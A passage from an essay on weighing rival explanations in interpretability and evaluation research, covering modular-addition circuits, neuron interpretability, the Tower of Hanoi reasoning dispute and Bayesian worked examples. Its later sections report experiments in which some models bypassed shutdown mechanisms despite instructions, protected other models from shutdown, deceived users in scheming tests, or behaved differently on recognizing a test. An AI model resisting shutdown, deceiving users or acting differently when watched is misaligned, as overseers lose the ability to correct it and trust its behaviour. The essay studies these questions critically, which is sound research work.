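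They also looked for tests on which the accounts differ. If a neuron only has to signal whether its total is zero, it shouldn't matter whether a non-zero total is positive or negative. So they changed the neurons, which had output zero for every negative total, to ignore the sign. Across 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell, which the grid account gives no reason to expect. Reversing the sign of one input's numbers, which stops them from cancelling the other's, reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both did not reduce it.

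Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later ran the same interventions on a network for which they knew the card-checking account couldn't hold, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore weaker support for the account than it had seemed, though failing them could have refuted it.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The network stores a small set of points, and the grids only move these points into one another's places. With five cards, the points can be spaced evenly on a sphere in four dimensions, one for each card, and they change places just as the cards do. So a neuron's inputs come from the grids, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and are the same for all shuffles that treat a certain card alike, as Stander and colleagues had said. Wu and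 colleagues think both teams described the individual neurons correctly but lacked a precise picture of how the neurons work together.

Their account also explained why networks learn one set of four-by-four grids far more often than another set of the same size, a puzzle Chughtai and colleagues had noticed earlier. It implies that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first set and at least 100 for the second.

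Wu and colleagues tested this on the premise that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than trying every input. They wrote a program that builds an idealized network from the explanation, then calculates how far the real network could depart from it. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. A similar program based on the card-checking account gave no guarantee for any of them.

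A wrong explanation is unlikely to produce a tight guarantee, so this is strong evidence for the new account in those 45 networks. For about half of the networks, the new account produced no guarantee either, and Wu and colleagues could see that many of these networks departed from it. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. They admit that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof requires choices that may be too pessimistic.

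### Several mechanisms or one?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock, Pizza and the methods of simpler networks are all versions of one algorithm. That algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders.

One way to add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock is to find the answer's remainders when divided by 4 and by 3, which are both 1. The first remainder narrows the answer to 1, 5 or 9, and the second to 1, 4, 7 or 10. Only 1 is on both lists, so it is the answer. This exact method doesn't work on a clock with 59 or 113 hours, because those numbers are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate lists. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers close together on one of the network's circles,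 and the right answer is the number that the groups have in common.

They derive a formula for how many circles a network needs. On a clock with 113 hours, it implies that four randomly chosen circles give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. On a clock a thousand times as large, ten are enough. The formula therefore predicts that the number of circles grows slowly with the size of the clock. That prediction could have failed, but the number they found in trained networks did grow slowly. The calculation assumes that each neuron follows a single wave, which they checked in networks with one to four layers.

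If McCracken and colleagues are right, Clock and Pizza are rivals at one level of description but not at another. They compare the abstract algorithm to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. Someone who claims only that networks find the answer by combining overlapping groups doesn't have to rule out Pizza. But someone who wants to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong still has to find out whether it adds angles or takes midpoints, since only the second method has trouble with opposite numbers. The abstract algorithm may also have rivals that nobody has thought of.

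### Can the evidence single out one mechanism?

Each of these disputes ended when somebody found a new test or a better description. Two papers from 2025 examine whether such a test always exists.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They tried two strategies for finding an explanation, and neither led to a unique answer. When they looked first for the part of a network that does the job and then interpreted it, several parts could reproduce the network's behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. When they started with an algorithm and looked for where the network carries it out, several algorithms could pass the causal tests, and a single algorithm could pass them in several places.

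A tiny invented network shows how this can happen. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The first neuron outputs the sum of the inputs. The second outputs the sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative. The network's output is the first neuron's output minus twice the second's. Two explanations describe every activation correctly. In one, the first neuron detects "at least one", the second detects "both", and the network computes "at least one but not both". In the other, the network adds two binary digits, and the second neuron holds the digit to carry, which the network removes from the sum.

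These two researchers' descriptions may both be true, in which case they aren't rivals. So several explanations can fit without being rivals, and the result weakens mechanism claims less than its title suggests. It weakens them more when the explanations place the computation in different parts of the network, because somebody who wants to remove a behaviour has to know which part to change. Méloux and colleagues suggest one possible remedy, a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. It is unclear how far results from tiny networks apply to large ones. A large network has more parts that could do the same job, but it also handles more kinds of input on which two explanations might make different predictions.

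Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined the method of starting with an algorithm and testing whether a network implements it. The researcher picks an intermediate value in the algorithm, such as the sum of two angles, and looks for a rule that translates the network's activations into that value. She then changes the activations and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would if she changed that value. In most papers the rule is linear, which roughly means it can only take weighted sums of activations. Sutter and colleagues allowed rules of any complexity and proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that for any network and any algorithm, some rule will match the two.

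A codebreaker who is allowed to invent a new codebook for every text has the same problem, because she can read any message into any text. If every algorithm passes a test, passing it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and supports none of them.

Allowing only linear rules would make the test much harder to pass, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and nothing in the method supports that assumption. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off the complexity of a rule against the quality of the match. I would still count a match under a simple rule as evidence, provided the researcher chose the kind of rule in advance and also tried it on some algorithms that ought to fail.

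### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

A researcher has less freedom if she states her mechanism in terms of the network's own neurons, because they come with the network and she doesn't have to fit them. For years most of the field thought this was hopeless, usually because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). The standard example was a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate those concepts.

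In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped find the original examples, withdrew them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field, himself included, misread its evidence. He says that he and his colleagues published the only circuit he ever saw that seemed to show superposition, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another. He blames the confusing neurons in Inception v1 on faults in the network's design and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the network's last layer easy to interpret. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both have.

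Cammarata also offers a rival explanation for neurons that seem to do several jobs. He thinks a neuron starts with one use and grows into a neighbouring one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

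He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. The second problem is serious because people are good at finding a connection between two things once they know that a neuron responds to both. A fairer test is whether a description of a neuron lets somebody predict when it will fire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, report that short descriptions do allow this.

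Other groups have found support for parts of the idea. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already reported that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. It found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

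One of their examples shows how both sides can be right about the same neuron. The neuron fires on a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John". Somebody who looks only at what makes it fire will think it mixes unrelated concepts, while its effect suggests that it has a single function.

Not everyone accepts the new view. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the workings of the best models. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each piece of text in one model, and the loss rose by just 2.9 per cent. In a reply on LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*,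 inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so a complete account of what it does with one word has far more parts.

The new evidence makes it likely that most neurons in current language models do something we can describe, and superposition is no longer the only serious explanation for the neurons that don't seem to. That helps with the problem Sutter and colleagues raised, but it doesn't settle which mechanism the neurons form. Chughtai's and Stander's teams studied the same kind of network and both described its individual neurons largely correctly, but they disagreed about what the network was computing. Neurons we can describe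 can be useful even when the mechanism is unknown. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their descriptions usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

### Estimating the probability of one mechanism claim

Suppose a team claims that a language model works out which day is three days after Friday by adding angles on a circle of seven days. Nobody has proposed another mechanism. The probabilities that follow are assumptions, and readers can substitute their own.

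1. *State the claim.* The team says that this model gets most of its answers to such questions by adding angles. A model that takes midpoints on the same circle would be a rival. The claim is about one model and says nothing yet about others.

2. *Set the prior and the catch-all.* The cases above don't supply a success rate, because they are here precisely because they met rivals. Assume a prior of 0.3. Give half of the remaining 0.7 to mechanisms that use the circle in some other way, and half to everything else, such as a memorized table of 49 answers.

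3. *Count the ablation.* The team removes the circle from the model's activations, and the answers become useless. Assume that this result had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true, 0.8 if the model uses the circle in another way, and 0.1 otherwise. The claim rises from 0.3 to 0.46. Other uses of the circle rise from 0.35 to 0.48, so they are now slightly more probable than the claim itself.

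4. *Count a test that separates the mechanisms.* The team checks whether the right answer gets a lower score when the two points are nearly opposite on the circle, and finds that it doesn't. Assume probabilities of 0.9 if the claim is true, 0.2 if the model uses the circle in another way, and 0.3 otherwise, and assume that the two tests are independent under each hypothesis. The claim rises to 0.79.

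5. *Count the lack of rivals.* One other group has worked on this behaviour, and it took the circle for granted. Assume a likelihood ratio of 1.1, about the same as for the ten groups that made a fifth of the effort. The claim rises to 0.80.

The table repeats the calculation for other priors, always dividing the rest equally between the two kinds of alternative.

| Assumed prior | After the ablation | After the separating test | After counting the lack of rivals |
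|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In every row, most of the change in the claim's probability comes from the separating test and almost none from the lack of rivals. But the team could design that test only because it had thought of another way the network might use the circle. If the team had stopped after the ablation, the lack of rivals would have raised the claim's probability from 0.46 to no more than 0.49.

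A proper search for other mechanisms would add more support. With a ratio of 2, the claim in the middle row would end at 0.88. Such searches may become rarer, at least at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team, which once aimed mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, has moved towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months.

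If the team goes on to claim that language models in general add days by rotating round a circle, it needs a separate probability for that claim. Zhong and colleagues changed a network's mechanism by changing how its attention worked, while keeping the task and data the same. If we assume that, when this model uses the mechanism, a differently built model has an even chance of using it too, the probability that both use it is 0.40, half the probability for this model alone.

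## A single explanation of a model's behaviour in an evaluation

Most people who want to explain a language model's behaviour can't examine its neurons, so they rely on the results of an evaluation, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A low score may mean that the tasks were too hard for the model, that nobody could have done them, or that the instructions seemed to ask for something else. Readers usually see the score with one explanation of it, often in the paper's title.

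### Four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave puzzles to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The team, at Apple, could make each puzzle harder without changing its rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
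- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, in (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order.

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, or short pieces of text. They made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. Most of them failed River Crossing with three pairs, although that puzzle takes only 11 moves. They also wrote less reasoning as they neared the size at which they failed, even though they had plenty of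 tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the result shows that even the latest reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they were trained on. The programmer Simon Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, and attributed this to its title.

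The paper contains another explanation. Models made around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have met few of them in training. Attributing the poor River Crossing results to a gap in the training data is a much smaller claim than attributing them to a barrier to reasoning.

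### Lawsen's reply

In the same month Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, offered other explanations for three of the four puzzles.

River Crossing had the most obvious flaw. Shojaee and colleagues tested it with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, and the puzzle has no solution at those sizes. A perfect reasoner would also have scored zero on them, so the models' zeros have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are not evidence about reasoning.

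In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the *minimum* sequence of moves, but the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any valid one, so a model that took the instruction literally was attempting a harder task than the one it was graded on. A rerun without the word "minimum" would test this.

Lawsen attributed the models' failure on the Tower of Hanoi to the length of the answer. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges running few trials.

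But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, 4 per cent of the allowance. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they reached the token limit, and suggests that they misjudge how much they can write and stop early. If he is right, a model that stops early should leave a list of moves that is correct up to that point.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the lists contained wrong moves early on. With eight disks the first mistake came around the 40th or 50th of the 255 moves, and with ten disks around the 100th of 1,023. So the length of the answer can't be the main reason for failure at these sizes. They also checked whether chance caused the failures, since a language model normally chooses each token partly at random. DeepSeek-R1 had solved 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles with the randomness on, and it still failed at that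 size when they switched the randomness off.

They accepted some of the criticism. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and pointed out that most models had failed at River Crossing starting at three pairs.

Another of their findings is weaker than it looks. They gave the models an algorithm for two of the puzzles, and the models did no better. They took this as a sign that the models can't follow logical steps. But models that can write a program for the Tower of Hanoi already have the algorithm, so the hint added nothing. The algorithm for Checker Jumping was a trial-and-error search, which tries a move and backs up if it reaches a dead end, so a model that followed it still had to find the solution itself.

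### The reruns

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran two of the disputed puzzles, River Crossing and the Tower of Hanoi, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. They used only solvable River Crossing puzzles. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Shojaee's team had used for three pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few solutions exist. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

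That last result could reflect impressive reasoning, but it could also come from repeating one simple routine. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, until everyone is across. Every actor stays with the right agent, so this never breaks a rule. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings, all of which follow the same routine. Shojaee and colleagues fairly objected that a boat for four changes the nature of the puzzle.

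For the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, and often moved disks back and forth legally without making progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoided the length problem more simply, by using at most eight disks.

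If length isn't the cause, the models may be making occasional mistakes. Suppose a solver gets each move right with probability 0.999, whatever the size of the puzzle. It will finish the five-disk puzzle 97 per cent of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 77 per cent, the ten-disk puzzle 36 per cent and the twelve-disk puzzle 2 per cent. On a chart this looks like a sudden collapse, though the solver is just as accurate on each move of the larger puzzles.

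Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on nine kinds of puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They reasoned that accuracy should decline gradually if a model carries out an algorithm and abruptly if it relies on pattern matching. But the same paper gives the formula for compounding slips and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse. An abrupt fall therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis, because both predict it.

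A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the 2025 results either, because at that rate a model that nearly always solves five disks would solve eight most of the time. The models must have made more mistakes per move in larger puzzles. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models without long working make fewer mistakes when researchers remove the record of earlier steps, which suggests that past errors lead to new ones. But past errors can't explain the first wrong move in an answer unless they were in the working before it.

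*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) separated planning from execution by telling the models the best strategy and asking for one move at a time, showing only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the small model o4-mini was then wrong at most 8 per cent of the time on any move. When most answers are right and the mistakes are independent, asking repeatedly and taking a vote reduces errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used methods of this kind to complete more than a million steps without a mistake.

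Voting failed in Checker Jumping because the models, though right on most moves, were wrong more than half the time on a few, and a vote on those moves confirms the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé solved this by having the model look eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. GPT-5.2 then solved 80 per cent of puzzles with 17 checkers a side, each of which takes 323 moves. Different models had trouble with different moves, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

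| Puzzle | What best explains the failures |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more disks | The answer doesn't fit into the tokens allowed. |
| Tower of Hanoi, about 8 to 12 disks | The models make mistakes in carrying out a method they can write down as a program. |
| River Crossing, six or more pairs, boat for three | The puzzle is impossible. |
| River Crossing, three to five pairs | The failures are real, but a different model had little trouble with three pairs. |
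| Checker Jumping | The models repeatedly get a few moves wrong, and which moves these are varies by model. |
| Blocks World | Still open. The instruction to find the shortest solution may have contributed. |

So Shojaee and colleagues were right that the models failed at something, but several of the failures had nothing to do with reasoning, as Lawsen argued. No single explanation covers all four puzzles. The original explanation still holds in one respect, which is that the models of early 2025 were limited in how reliably they could carry out a long procedure unaided. Whether that counts as a limit on reasoning depends partly on how "reasoning" is defined.

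The limit varied between models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps of a simple task in one answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, released the same year, carried out 120. Of the models Utsho and colleagues tested, GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of all puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 per cent, though accuracy still fell at the highest levels. They counted an incomplete answer as a collapse, so Lawsen's point about length applies to their study too. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. Neither test requires writing out a thousand moves, but a fundamental barrier to generalizable reasoning ought to have lowered the scores on both.

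### Instructions to shut down

A similar dispute began with experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Some models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Many people called this self-preservation.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* proposed a more ordinary cause. The company's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's set-up and found that the model treated the task as its main goal. The researchers then made one change, stating in the prompt that complying with a shutdown took priority over the task, and the model stopped resisting.

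This is strong evidence against a drive to survive that overrides instructions, because such a drive should have persisted under a clearer prompt. It is much weaker evidence that the original prompt was ambiguous. Suppose the model has some tendency to avoid shutdown so that it can finish its work, but a firm enough instruction outweighs that tendency. The clearer prompt would then end the resistance too. Critics made this objection, and some added that the original wording hadn't been very ambiguous. A pupil who is told during a quiz to hand over his pen when somebody comes for it doesn't usually think the quiz entitles him to hide it.

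Palisade had also tried firmer wording, which reduced the resistance, but some of OpenAI's models still resisted. The group's 2026 paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The clarity of the instruction made a difference, as Google DeepMind would expect. But models were *less* likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. An explanation based on unclear priorities does not easily account for this, because those instructions are supposed to take priority over a user's request.

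The two groups disagreed less than their readers did. BlueDot, which published a one-week attempt to replicate the experiment, describes the dispute as one between ambiguity and self-preservation. But people on both sides came to attribute much of the behaviour to a tendency to complete the task, as the title of Palisade's paper now suggests. When people debate two explanations, it can seem that there are no others.

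One could test the third explanation by leaving the model no work to finish, or by telling it that another program will complete the work after the shutdown. If the model resists only to finish the task, it should stop resisting. If it still resists, a more general tendency to keep itself running becomes more probable.

Other researchers have been quicker to list alternatives. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of models that acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying patterns in human writing, that they may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or that there may be "something resembling AI solidarity". Because the study lists these possibilities, its readers at least know that the cause is unsettled.

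### Control conditions

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend, repeats the mistakes of the 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They say the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had too little theory. In the best-known case, the psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim, who seemed to sign in sentences. When Terrace studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was largely repeating signs his teachers had just made.

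One of their complaints is that studies of scheming often lack control conditions, which are versions of the test without the supposed cause. Without a control, the rate of deception can't support any particular motive. Suppose a model deceives its user in 12 of 100 runs when honesty would get it replaced, which sounds like self-protection. If it also deceives its user in 11 of 100 runs when nobody has mentioned replacement, the threat explains almost none of the deception.

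People who run such studies have a reasonable defence. Many of the studies set out to show that a behaviour can happen, and one well-documented case is enough for that, even without a control. A company deciding whether to let a model manage its servers also needs to know that the model might evade a shutdown, whatever the reason. Some of these studies also vary the conditions, as both teams did in the shutdown dispute.

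But the defence covers only the claim that the behaviour occurs. Anyone who names a motive in the title is making a claim about causes, and needs the comparison with rival explanations. The cause also affects what developers should do. If unclear instructions were to blame, developers could rewrite them, whereas a general tendency to resist shutdown would call for different training.

### Five rivals to check every time

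Some explanations fit so many evaluation results that a reader should check them whether or not anyone has proposed them.

| Standing rival | Comparison that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The test is faulty. | Have a person or a program solve every task, and run correct and incorrect answers through the scoring program. |
| The model trained on the test data. | Compare its scores on old tasks and on new ones of equal difficulty, or change a detail that changes the answer. |
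| The instructions were unclear. | State which demand takes priority, and change nothing else. |
| The model was playing a role. | Keep the facts and the incentives, but remove wording that suggests a story. |
| The model recognized that it was being tested. | Compare runs that look like a test with runs that look like everyday use. |

A scorer can give results that are too high or too low, so the first check matters for good results as well as bad ones. Solving the River Crossing puzzles by computer before giving them to the models would have exposed the impossible ones.

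Training on the test data usually makes a model look better than it is. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible case in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 papers, which suggests that the 2025 papers were easier, but models did worse on them. The older problems had been public for longer, so the models may have trained on them. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) uses 149 altered versions of familiar puzzles to catch models that recall the original answer instead of working out the right one. OpenAI's o3 solved 89 of them, and GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long working first, solved 44. A low score on the altered puzzles might only mean that they are hard, so it is more informative to compare it with the model's score on the originals.

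In the shutdown experiments, role-play was a plausible explanation because the phrase "allow yourself to be shut down" mostly occurs in stories about rogue machines. Wording that mentioned only the computer seems to have made little difference, which is evidence against role-play.

The last rival explanation, that the model recognized the test, is the hardest to exclude. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or may do what it infers the researchers are looking for. Its written reasoning sometimes mentions the test, but a lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognize it. Evidence from inside the network may help to tell whether it did.

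Several of these explanations can be true at once, so they conflict only over what the main cause was. An evaluation can have both unclear instructions and a story-like setting, and a comparison that changes both can't separate their effects.

Passing all five checks makes a proposed explanation considerably more probable. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.4, each of the five standing rivals with 0.1, and all other explanations together with 0.1. Suppose also that each check has an 80% chance of detecting its rival if that rival is the true cause, and never raises a false alarm. If the result passes all five, the probability of the proposed explanation rises to 0.67. Perfect checks would raise it only to 0.8, because none of them tests for explanations other than the five rivals.

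### Rivals proposed by AI models

A researcher can now get fifty other explanations of a result from an AI model within a minute. If none of them holds up, the researcher may be too quick to report that an extensive search found no rival.

Lawsen's reply is an early example of a person and a model working together to explain a model's behaviour in an evaluation. Lawsen says Claude Opus did most of the writing and deserved to be first author. But it was Lawsen who noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, which turned out to be the most secure point in the reply.

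A model may still search badly for rival explanations, even though models are far more capable now. If it mostly reuses existing ideas, it will readily suggest the five standing rivals, which are all in the literature, but will tend to miss an explanation that isn't. If it stays close to its first attempts, asking for fifty explanations may produce variations on the first five. Ten runs of one model share all their training, so they aren't equivalent to ten independent groups. A model that favours its own output also shouldn't judge which rivals deserve a test.

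Suppose an explanation has a probability of 0.2, and that if it is false, the true one is equally likely to be a standing rival or something new. Suppose also that a model would suggest the true explanation with probability 0.9 if it is a standing rival and 0.1 if it is new. When the original explanation is false, the model therefore misses the true one half the time. If the original explanation is true, suppose there is a 0.9 chance that every rival the model suggests fails its test. Finding no rival then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises the explanation's probability from 0.2 to 0.31. That is almost as much as the ten independent research groups contributed earlier.

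But if the researcher has already excluded the standing rivals, only new explanations are left, and the model misses those nine times in ten. The ratio is then 0.9/0.9, so the search adds no evidence. Asking a model is therefore an easy way to go through the checklist of standing rivals but a poor substitute for looking for new ones.

Models can contribute to original work in mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems. A mathematician can check a proposed proof, but testing a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour requires an experiment. Models can help with these experiments too. Changing a prompt and doing a few hundred new runs costs little, and a model that tests each rival explanation it suggests contributes much more than one that only lists them.

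Researchers can also measure how good such a search is by planting faults in a set of evaluations, some of familiar kinds and some of kinds that nobody has described in print, and counting how many the model finds. If it finds eight of ten familiar faults and one of ten unfamiliar ones, a later report that "the model found no other explanation" is fairly good evidence against a familiar fault but little evidence against an unfamiliar one. All the planted faults must be unpublished, since a model trained on Lawsen's reply will easily find the fault in River Crossing.
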